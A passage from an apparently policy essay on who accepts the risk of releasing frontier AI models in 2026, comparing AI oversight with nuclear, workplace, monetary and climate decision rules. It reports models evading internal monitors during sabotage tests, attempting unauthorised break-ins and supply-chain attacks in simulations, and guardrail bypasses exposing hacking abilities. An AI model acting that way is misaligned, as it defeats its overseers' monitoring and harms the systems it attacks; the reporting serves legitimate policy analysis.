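The NSA's director therefore decides which models need closer review. The order does not assign anyone to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If officials still have doubts on the thirtieth day, the order makes no provision for this, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

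The ban on licensing was partly a matter of law. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless presents the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory system, because a regulator would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

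The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review fails if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days are too few to find the risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's representative Chris Lehane wanted CAISI, the American testing institute, to run the evaluations instead of the NSA.

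### The export controls of June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used much stronger powers. Anthropic had just publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced Mythos 5. The Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone.

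According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails that gave access to the hacking abilities behind them. Anthropic said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter and that the government's letter did not specify the concern, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter.

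The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers describe applying these rules to AI models as novel. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill before Congress would have given it the power it now claimed to have. But the lawyers also think the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record.

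The regulation applies only where there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach such users. So the department answered part of the value question, but in a letter it kept from the public. Outsiders could not see how large the risk was, or how far it would have to fall before the department accepted it.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the more powerful model, came back first, for a small group. There is a case for this, since the operators of a power grid have much to gain from finding their own flaws before an attacker does. That is one answer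 to whose benefit justifies the risk, but the government had published no criteria for choosing the group.

CAISI's tests reportedly had little effect on the result. Transformer adds that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the White House had begun its response. It credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. This account relies largely on reporting about private conversations, so it shows who took part more reliably than why they prevailed.

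### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that the reason was security.

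OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, publicly stating that it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

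OpenAI's planned launch shows that the company had already accepted the risk on 26 June. The administration restricted the model, then accepted the risk and cleared the model twelve days later. Officials may have learned something reassuring in the meantime, or the partners may have used the time to repair their systems. The public could not tell, and had no official standard to consult, because the benchmark for deciding which models deserved attention was not due until 1 August.

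According to Transformer, CAISI, the testing institute that OpenAI had wanted in charge of evaluations, again played only a peripheral part in both the delay and the clearance.

### A framework that stays private

An official told the press that the White House had finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Even companies that had received a briefing were unsure how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would see their models. According to Axios, the framework used the idea of a sufficient national risk without defining it.

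The White House had no plans to publish the document, which was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This mattered in Britain, whose institute had temporarily lost its early access to American models that autumn.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, but they do not apply to the rules of the process, such as who makes the decision, how long it may take, and what happens if the developer disagrees.

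### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical"

The framework was a few days old when OpenAI reported a model more dangerous than any it had released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

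OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A different unreleased model had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which gave the company another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in training on its latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

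By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model discovered and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to measure its skill with known ones. In the same post the company announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

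These restrictions kept the tool from some defenders as well as from attackers, and OpenAI decided how many defenders to exclude. The company acknowledged that the restrictions would prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and repairing their own flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What OpenAI's own rules required

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, the company had to halt further development until it specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development as well as after release. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

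Whether OpenAI followed these rules is debatable. It delayed the release, stopped some training and spent heavily on monitoring, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls instead of halting completely. OpenAI could reply that in August it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. It restarted the largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

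The promised update was late. On 18 August, with Astra already under test, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI stated that the safeguards for a Critical model must prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and must detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI may have settled on this requirement internally some time before, but it published it in the same post as its conclusion that Astra met the requirement, so outsiders had no chance to ask beforehand whether it was strict enough.

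The framework also leaves the decision to the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends a course of action, top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no probability below which the risk of such harm counts as sufficiently small.

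One of OpenAI's test results shows how much depends on the word "sufficiently". In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made five of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36%

against Astra, and about 93% against its predecessor. Real attackers should do worse, because OpenAI has further layers of protection and its test prompts were deliberately hard. The improvement is large. But the newer model can also do more for an attacker who gets through, and the percentages cannot show whether the trade is acceptable.

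OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of those further layers on the day of the release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

### Did any public body accept the remaining risk?

The US government examined Astra before its release. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling the review a "productive process". He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He did not say that officials had approved the model. They may have cleared it, asked for changes or only looked at it. Because the framework is private, outsiders do not know which of these a review is supposed to produce.

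Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the model went on the market. It reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI had added a note to the system card on 9 September saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

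On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that both models had compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any route for an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, which OpenAI had released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

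The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Even so, the institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

A public body supported OpenAI's rating about three months after the first Astra model went on sale. This partly answers a criticism from the Michael Dukakis Institute, which had objected that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and made the assessment itself. But the public body had no power to rule on whether the public should bear the risk. The British government's cyber security agency responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the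 possible victims to deal with a risk that OpenAI accepted.

No public body is on record as accepting Astra's remaining risk. Because OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, the EU's AI Office can question how the company sets its criteria, but that is different from approving a release.

### Licensing, a voluntary scheme or an emergency?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. Its main evidence is that OpenAI agreed to limit its own models two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's off the market. On this view, OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to its rival, and the scheme was "voluntary" in name only.

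Critics on the right said much the same, so the charge is not simply partisan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary system of prior approval. However, OpenAI's motive is an inference. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest gentler pressures that could have had the same effect, since companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

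CSIS reads the order as a light-touch scheme that was unlikely to change what developers did, because most of the major ones had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. This is a fair reading of the text, which explicitly bans licensing. It was a poor forecast, because within a month the government had blocked two models and delayed a third. But the order CSIS was analysing did not authorise any of these actions.

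The remaining view is that the government responded to an emergency with the tools it had. Mayer Brown's lawyers come close to this view when they observe that the June letter leaves room for more precise controls later, and even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The argument is strongest for 12 June, when officials had a report that the guardrails on a powerful product had failed and had no law written for the purpose. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, which was not yet on the market. It also doesn't explain why the framework was still private in October, since officials who act first in an emergency should explain afterwards.

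A licensing system exists if a company cannot release a model after officials refuse. The refusal for Mythos and Fable had legal force, at least until a court rules otherwise. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 against the government's wishes, but the company behaved as though it needed permission. No public evidence shows that officials could have stopped Astra or wanted to. "De facto licensing" therefore describes the government's conduct in June and early July well, but it is unproven for September.

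### Somebody decided, so was there a circle?

These events are the best objection to describing American AI policy as circular deference. In every case somebody made a decision.

| Decision | Who found the facts | Who judged the risk | Published standard | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Mythos (April) | Anthropic and the UK institute | Anthropic | None from the government | Anthropic's |
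| Block Mythos and Fable (12 June) | An American company and, reportedly, CAISI | The Commerce Department, under White House influence | None for AI models | Anthropic's; the letter stayed private |
| Limit GPT-5.6, then clear it (June and July) | OpenAI and the administration | The White House | None | OpenAI's |
| Release GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI, with a private US review | OpenAI | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's |

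All four decisions meet the first condition of the three-part test, because each required an estimate of the harm and a judgement about how much of it to accept. None clearly meets the second condition, since Anthropic restricted Mythos without waiting for a ruling, the White House did not wait for CAISI, and OpenAI released Astra on its own judgement. The objection therefore succeeds for these releases.

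Officials and companies kept deciding individual cases, but that did not settle who should write the general rule. Altman told Axios that after he testified to Congress in 2023 he expected it to establish a "basic framework" for advanced AI, which it has not done. He thought people found it hard to know how to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Congressman Lieu's remark that legislators lack the necessary knowledge suggests that some in Congress agreed. There would be circular deference over the general rule if Congress as a whole were waiting for experts to tell it how much risk to allow while the experts waited for Congress. The evidence is too thin to show this, because Lieu is only one member of Congress and Altman is a developer with an interest in the outcome.

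Most of these decisions come closest to circular deference on the third condition, that nobody has to give reasons. The government made decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6, but there was no public account of them. For Astra, a company published a long account, but outsiders could not identify any government decision.

This difference affects the remedy. If the government had published its reasons in June, Congress and the companies could have disputed them. More explanation from OpenAI in September would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI cannot accept a risk on the public's behalf.

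Public reasons need not give anything away to attackers. Suppose that an official valued a month's delay to a model at $1 billion and put the damage from a severe attack at $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. By the cut-off formula she should delay the model if the chance that releasing it now would lead to such an attack is above

1 / (1 + 200) ≈ 0.5%.

She could publish those figures and her estimate of the chance, none of which were public in June, without describing any vulnerabilities. Others might then reply that human lives do not belong in such a calculation, or that a month's delay costs defenders far more than $1 billion.

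Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened. But an excluded organisation could not show that officials had treated it unfairly, because only the government and a few companies have seen the rules.

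A court may still make the Commerce Department give some reasons for the June letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers. If the case proceeds, the department will have to defend its reading of the law, but it could win on that point without saying how much risk it would have accepted.

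## What rules have made someone answerable in other fields?

A court can make officials defend their legal powers without making them say how much risk they would accept. In some other fields, somebody has to give that answer in advance or by a set date. Nuclear regulators publish numerical limits on risk. A politician sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and British ministers have to respond to their climate advisers by a legal deadline. Some scholars have also proposed that advisers describe several options and their consequences, then let politicians choose.

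### America's nuclear safety goals

In 1954 the US Congress required nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" and left the regulator to decide what that meant. For decades nobody put a number on it. Hossein Nourbakhsh writes in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a whole reactor. Regulators made cautious assumptions about certain imagined accidents and required several layers of protection against them. They did not say how much risk was left, or why it was acceptable.

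The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania prompted an effort to set numerical safety goals for nuclear plants. An advisory body of reactor experts urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt such goals and drafted a trial set in 1980. The experts knew that setting them was mainly a social and political task, and they offered their numbers as a starting point for discussion. For example, they cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours it generates, and they proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two.

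In the two-player model of the deadlock, this is the visible first move that leaves the other side a question to answer. The commissioners did answer. They published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted a final policy in August 1986. Its main principle is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. Two numerical objectives define this:

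- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of early death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The commissioners explained that 0.1% was low enough for people living near a plant to have no special concern about it. They answered the value question publicly, with a reason, and left engineers to determine the factual question of whether a given plant meets the objectives.

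### What 0.1% allows

A method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts the objectives into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. These are 0.1% of the existing risks, so an American's yearly chance of dying would be about 1 in 2,000 from an accident and 1 in 500 from cancer.

Suppose 500,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant. About 1,000 of them would die of cancer each year without it, and the objective allows one more death per year. If only 5,000 people lived there, the objective would allow one more death per century. Both plants would meet the objective equally well, because the objective limits the risk to each person and not the number of deaths. The advisory body pointed this out in 1985. Whether a plant near a city should have to be safer than a remote one is a separate question of values.

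Engineers cannot count deaths from accidents that have not happened, so they use stand-ins. In assessing changes to existing plants, the NRC looks for a chance of severe damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a chance of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000 a year. A plant exactly at the second limit meets the objective for early death if such a release would kill the average person within a mile with a probability of no more than 5%:

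10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

These figures come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts and people fail. The results can be unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The first calculations made an accident at the newer plant about 13 times as likely as at the older one. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. A limit of 1 in 10,000 means little if recalculation alone can change an estimate that much.

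### Goals that never became binding

The commissioners had the same worry. In 1990 they reviewed risk assessments from a sample of plants and found that the plants did better than the objectives required. But they judged the uncertainties too large to make the objectives a condition of a licence. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would instead use the objectives to judge whether its regulations in general were strict enough. NRC staff later wrote that the policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced other decisions, such as when to require safety improvements at existing plants.

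The objectives also cover only deaths. In 1997 NRC staff, with Chernobyl in mind, observed that an accident can make land uninhabitable without killing many people. In 2000 they suggested adding a general statement about harm to the environment, but the commissioners declined to revise the policy. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, and most of the advisory body favoured doing so. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on costs and benefits, and the text of the safety goals has not changed since 1986. They did at least rule on the question and give a reason, which was that economic damage should not have the same standing as public health.

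The NRC has given companies more say over the standard. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that, under optional licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, applicants must use measures of overall risk that the NRC finds acceptable to show that a new reactor is safe. In its reply to public comments, the NRC (2026) confirmed that applicants may use the 1986 objectives or propose their own. One commenter wanted the agency to set a number for acceptable risk. Another thought a company could not realistically develop a new measure of risk within a single application, since regulators had taken years to develop theirs.

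The NRC has a technical reason for this flexibility, which is that "core damage" may have no clear meaning in a molten salt reactor. It also wrote that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". An applicant may now propose an answer to the value question, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, but the NRC must accept that answer before the plant can operate.

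The safety goals still prevent the circular deference that the three-part test describes. The commissioners cannot say they are waiting for engineers to tell them how much risk is acceptable, because they published an answer forty years ago. But a plant would not lose its licence solely for missing the objectives.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses two sets of limits to divide risk into three regions, as its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower limit are broadly acceptable. In between, a company has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point where any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the limits as one person's yearly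 chance of death.

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

A worker who spent a 40-year career at the upper limit would have a chance of dying from the job of

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 seems high because of how HSE chose it. Risktec reports that it was close to the risk that people already ran in the most dangerous work, such as mining, demolition and deep-sea fishing. This is the "bootstrapping" that the 1980 study of acceptable risk described, using past practice as the standard. Past practice is better evidence of what miners and fishermen had put up with than of what they would have chosen. The limit is also lenient for other industries. Risktec notes that offshore oil and gas installations typically do better, so an operator there could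 stay within it without special effort.

The duty to keep reducing risk therefore matters more than the upper limit in most workplaces. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, because the company and the regulator have to argue in each case about what is reasonably practicable. American regulators are moving the other way on routine exposure to radiation. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the NRC proposed in July 2026 to remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping its numerical dose limits, which would then have to control exposure without that requirement.

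In Britain the regulator decides how much risk is tolerable and companies estimate the risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes the framework, which it developed for nuclear power and then extended to other industries. HSE received over 150 responses when it consulted on the wider version, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and reports that most were favourable. The consultation let outsiders dispute the framework's numbers, though companies and professional bodies are more likely to respond to a consultation than people who live beside a chemical plant.

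Numerical limits can also acquire an authority they don't deserve. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues accept that industry widely uses HSE's document but, as the title suggests, object to how people use the targets. A company that treats 1 in 10,000 as a target may stop reducing risk once it gets there, even though the law expects it to continue in the middle region.

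### An inflation target and an open letter

The Bank of England's arrangement more cleanly separates choosing a goal from working out how to meet it. The chancellor, an elected politician, sets the inflation target, which was 2% a year in April 2026. The Monetary Policy Committee, made up of Bank officials and outside economists, forecasts inflation and sets interest rates to meet the target. Because setting the target is her job, the chancellor cannot claim to be waiting for economists to choose it, and once she has set it, the committee has no excuse for not knowing what she wants.

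If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank has to write an open letter to the chancellor. He has to write again after three months if the miss continues. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* lists what he has to explain:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and where it is likely to go;
- what the committee is doing about it, and how long it should take;
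- what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output;
- how its approach meets the government's objectives.

The rule requires a letter when inflation is too low as well as too high. If only high inflation required one, the committee could avoid embarrassment by keeping interest rates too high, which would reduce output and jobs.

The inflation target doesn't settle how much unemployment to risk for a quicker return to 2%. When prices rise too fast, higher interest rates can bring inflation down sooner, but they may also put people out of work. The committee's unelected experts decide how to make this trade-off, which is partly a question of values, and they have to explain their decision publicly. Betz and Douglas wanted scientists to state their value assumptions in much the same way.

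Under this rule, the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the chancellor in June, September and December 2025. HM Treasury (2025) opens with the June letter. Inflation was 3.8% in August (Bailey, 2025) and 3.2% in November, according to the December letter. The next letter (Bank of England, 2026) followed in April 2026, after inflation of 3.3% in March.

Anyone who reads the letters in order can check the committee's forecasts. In her September reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), the chancellor noted a forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% that month and fall to 3.6% by the end of the year. Her next reply to the Bank, also from HM Treasury, shows that by December the forecast had proved too high. Inflation had peaked at 3.8%, and the November figure was already well below the forecast for the end of the year.

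The improvement did not last. The chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), reports that in April 2026 the committee expected inflation to average 3.1% in the second quarter and then return to 3.3% because of higher energy costs from the war in Iran. After four exchanges of letters in less than a year, inflation was still more than a percentage point above the target.

The letters' failure to bring inflation back to 2% is weak evidence against the rule, because no central banker can prevent a war, and a committee that reacted to every rise in energy prices might do more harm than good. The rule's more serious weakness is that an explanation has no automatic consequence. The chancellor can "note" or "acknowledge" a forecast, as she did in these replies, without saying whether she thinks the committee made a mistake. The rule ensures that the public knows who is responsible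 for the miss and what reasons they give, but leaves Parliament and voters to decide whether those reasons are good enough.

### Ministers, climate advisers and a deadline

Unlike the Bank's experts, who make decisions themselves, Britain's Climate Change Committee only gives advice, so it is closer to the advisory bodies in the cases of BSE and Covid. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends a carbon budget, a legal cap on the greenhouse gases that the UK may emit over five years. Ministers then propose a budget to Parliament. If they choose a different level from the one the committee recommended, they have a duty to respond by publishing their reasons. They must also set each budget by a fixed date, so they cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence.

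The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, is the most recent test. The committee published its advice in 2025, and the law required a decision by the end of June 2026. The Environmental Audit Committee, a committee of MPs, examined the advice and endorsed it in March in *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The energy secretary laid the order before the Commons on 2 June. Miliband (2026) told MPs in *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* that it capped emissions at the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or an average of 107 million tonnes a year. That is about 87% below the 1990 level. The Environmental Audit Committee published the government's reply to its report on 11 June, before the Commons voted.

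On 24 June the Commons approved the carbon budget by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). Anyone can therefore find out who proposed the number, who recommended it and which MPs voted for it, which was not possible for the 2°C limit on warming.

However, the vote did not test the duty to give reasons, because ministers accepted the committee's figure. Miliband did offer reasons, including instability in world energy markets, but the Act requires an explanation only from ministers who depart from the advice. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so in the two-player model the rule works like a penalty on one of the possible answers as well as on silence. A minister who wants to avoid blame can adopt the committee's number and point to the committee if anyone objects. Deference could then become one-sided, with experts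 answering a value question that Parliament thinks it has answered itself.

We cannot tell from the seventh budget whether this happened. Ministers may have followed the advice because they found it convincing. As well as the target, the committee had given MPs a path to it, its costs and an analysis of the uncertainties, as Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) summarises. The vote gave opponents a chance to reject all of it. But scrutiny on the day was thinner than it might have been, because the Commons debated the budget together with two other climate measures, as the transcript from Westminster Brief (2026) shows.

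MPs also voted before seeing the UK government's plan for meeting the cap, which it promised to publish "as soon as is reasonably practical" after they approved the cap. A month before the vote, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced cuts to the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*. A government can answer its advisers on time and accept all their advice, but then fail to fund it. The budget period begins twelve years after the vote, so most of the ministers who set the cap will probably have left office before anyone knows whether Britain has met it.

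The choice of what to count also comes before the committee's advice. Carbon Brief's *How UK’s seventh carbon budget will deliver '£865bn’ in economic benefits* points out that Britain's legal targets leave out emissions from making imported goods. One reason is that the UK has no legal power over factories abroad. The committee can advise on how fast emissions within the targets should fall, but people debating its number can easily overlook the emissions that the number leaves out.

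### Advice as a set of options

Each of these arrangements relies on an official body with a defined job. Roger Pielke Jr., an environmental studies professor, wrote instead about how advisers should behave. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he argued that the right role for science depends on whether people share values and how uncertain the facts are. When a tornado approaches, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast almost settles what to do. In a dispute about abortion, people disagree about values, so no scientific finding will settle the dispute.

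Pielke distinguished two roles for experts in disputes where values conflict and the facts are uncertain. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the choice towards a favoured policy. An honest broker tries to widen the choice, or at least clarify it, so that the decision-maker can narrow it according to "his or her own preferences and values" (quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*). In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website such as Expedia. He considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but wants scientists to recognise when they are doing it.

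In this model, advisers answer the factual question for each option, and politicians answer the value question by choosing one. The model's appeal is like that of a travel website, where a traveller can compare flights and still decide for herself where to go. Its main difficulty is that somebody has decided which airlines to include and which flights appear at the top, and most people look no further than the first page. An adviser who lists options for a minister makes similar choices, and the minister may never learn what the adviser left out. The modellers who gave less attention to lockdowns in early March 2020 narrowed the choice in this way without advocating anything.

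Reviewers raised other objections. American Scientist found that Pielke had misrepresented research on how science and politics interact, and that this weakened his recommendations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* praised the book's clarity and common sense but found "irritating and serious flaws" in it. A more sympathetic essay, 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, observes that honest brokers are more often organisations than people. That seems right, because a committee can include members who favour different options, while a single scientist would have to argue against her own preferences. But a committee loses this advantage if it reports only its consensus, as SAGE did.

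The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a more demanding version for environmental policy. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they want experts to map alternative routes to a policy goal, along with each route's side effects and the value judgements built into the analysis. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, explains that experts would also examine how each route affects other aims, such as food security and reducing poverty. If the side effects are severe, policymakers should reconsider the means and even the goal.

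Suppose a government wants to limit warming to a certain level, and the cheapest route involves growing fuel crops on a large scale. If experts find that this would sharply raise food prices, the government could choose a more expensive route. If every route turns out to have serious drawbacks, it may have to reconsider the goal. What people learn about the means can therefore change their minds about the ends, and a single handover from scientists to politicians does not allow for that. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also ask experts to show where the values are in their work, and do not claim that experts can keep values out of it.

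The dialogue between climate scientists and negotiators before the Paris conference resembled this model, but the scientists had only two limits to compare, 1.5°C and 2°C. Ten policies that a government can adopt or reject make 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to repeat the analysis for each set of value assumptions. No group can analyze them all, so the experts have to choose a few, and politicians have to trust that choice.

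Time is another constraint. An international assessment can take years, while SAGE sometimes had days. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam defended consensus advice on the grounds that a prime minister who received conflicting views would ask which one to believe. That argument applies to maps of options too. Neither Pielke's model nor Edenhofer and Kowarsch's requires anybody to choose, so a minister who receives five well-described options can say that she will study them and leave the default in place.

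### What makes the rules work

The arrangements depend to different degrees on outcomes that people can measure, on long experience and on agreement about the aim.

| Arrangement | Measuring the outcome | Experience | Agreement on the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| American safety goals | Hardly possible; severe accidents are too rare | Since 1986 | Formal for deaths; no goal for contaminated land |
| British tolerability limits | Possible for common accidents, not for rare disasters | Since 1988 | Formal at the limits; case by case between them |
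| Inflation target | Monthly | Since 1997 | One number, set by the chancellor |
| Carbon budgets | Yearly | Since 2008 | In law, but 94 MPs opposed the latest budget |
| Maps of options | Depends on the subject | Few clear trials | Not needed at the start |

The Bank of England has the easiest conditions, because it learns each month whether it has missed its target and does not have to settle what counts as a miss. Nuclear regulators have no comparable check. To confirm from experience, with 95% confidence, that the chance of core damage was below 1 in 10,000 a year, they would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage, which would take 100 reactors 300 years. Until then they have to rely on calculations like the ones that changed so much for the two plants in Tennessee. This helps explain why the NRC never made its numerical goals binding, and it is a better reason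 than reluctance to decide.

Agreement on the aim matters as much as measurement. Emissions are fairly easy to count, but a new parliament can change a carbon budget's legal basis if enough MPs reject its purpose. The inflation target is more secure partly because most governments since 1997 have wanted roughly the same thing from the Bank. An open letter can expose poor performance against an agreed target, but it can't resolve a dispute about what the target should be.

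A duty to respond needs less evidence than the other arrangements. A minister can state by a given date how much risk she accepts, and why, even when nobody can yet measure the risk. To work as intended, the duty should apply whether she follows the advice or departs from it, which the Climate Change Act does not require. Her reasons may still be poor, and if the outcomes take decades to appear, Parliament must judge those reasons without knowing how the decision turned out.

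## Which rules would make someone answerable for AI risk?

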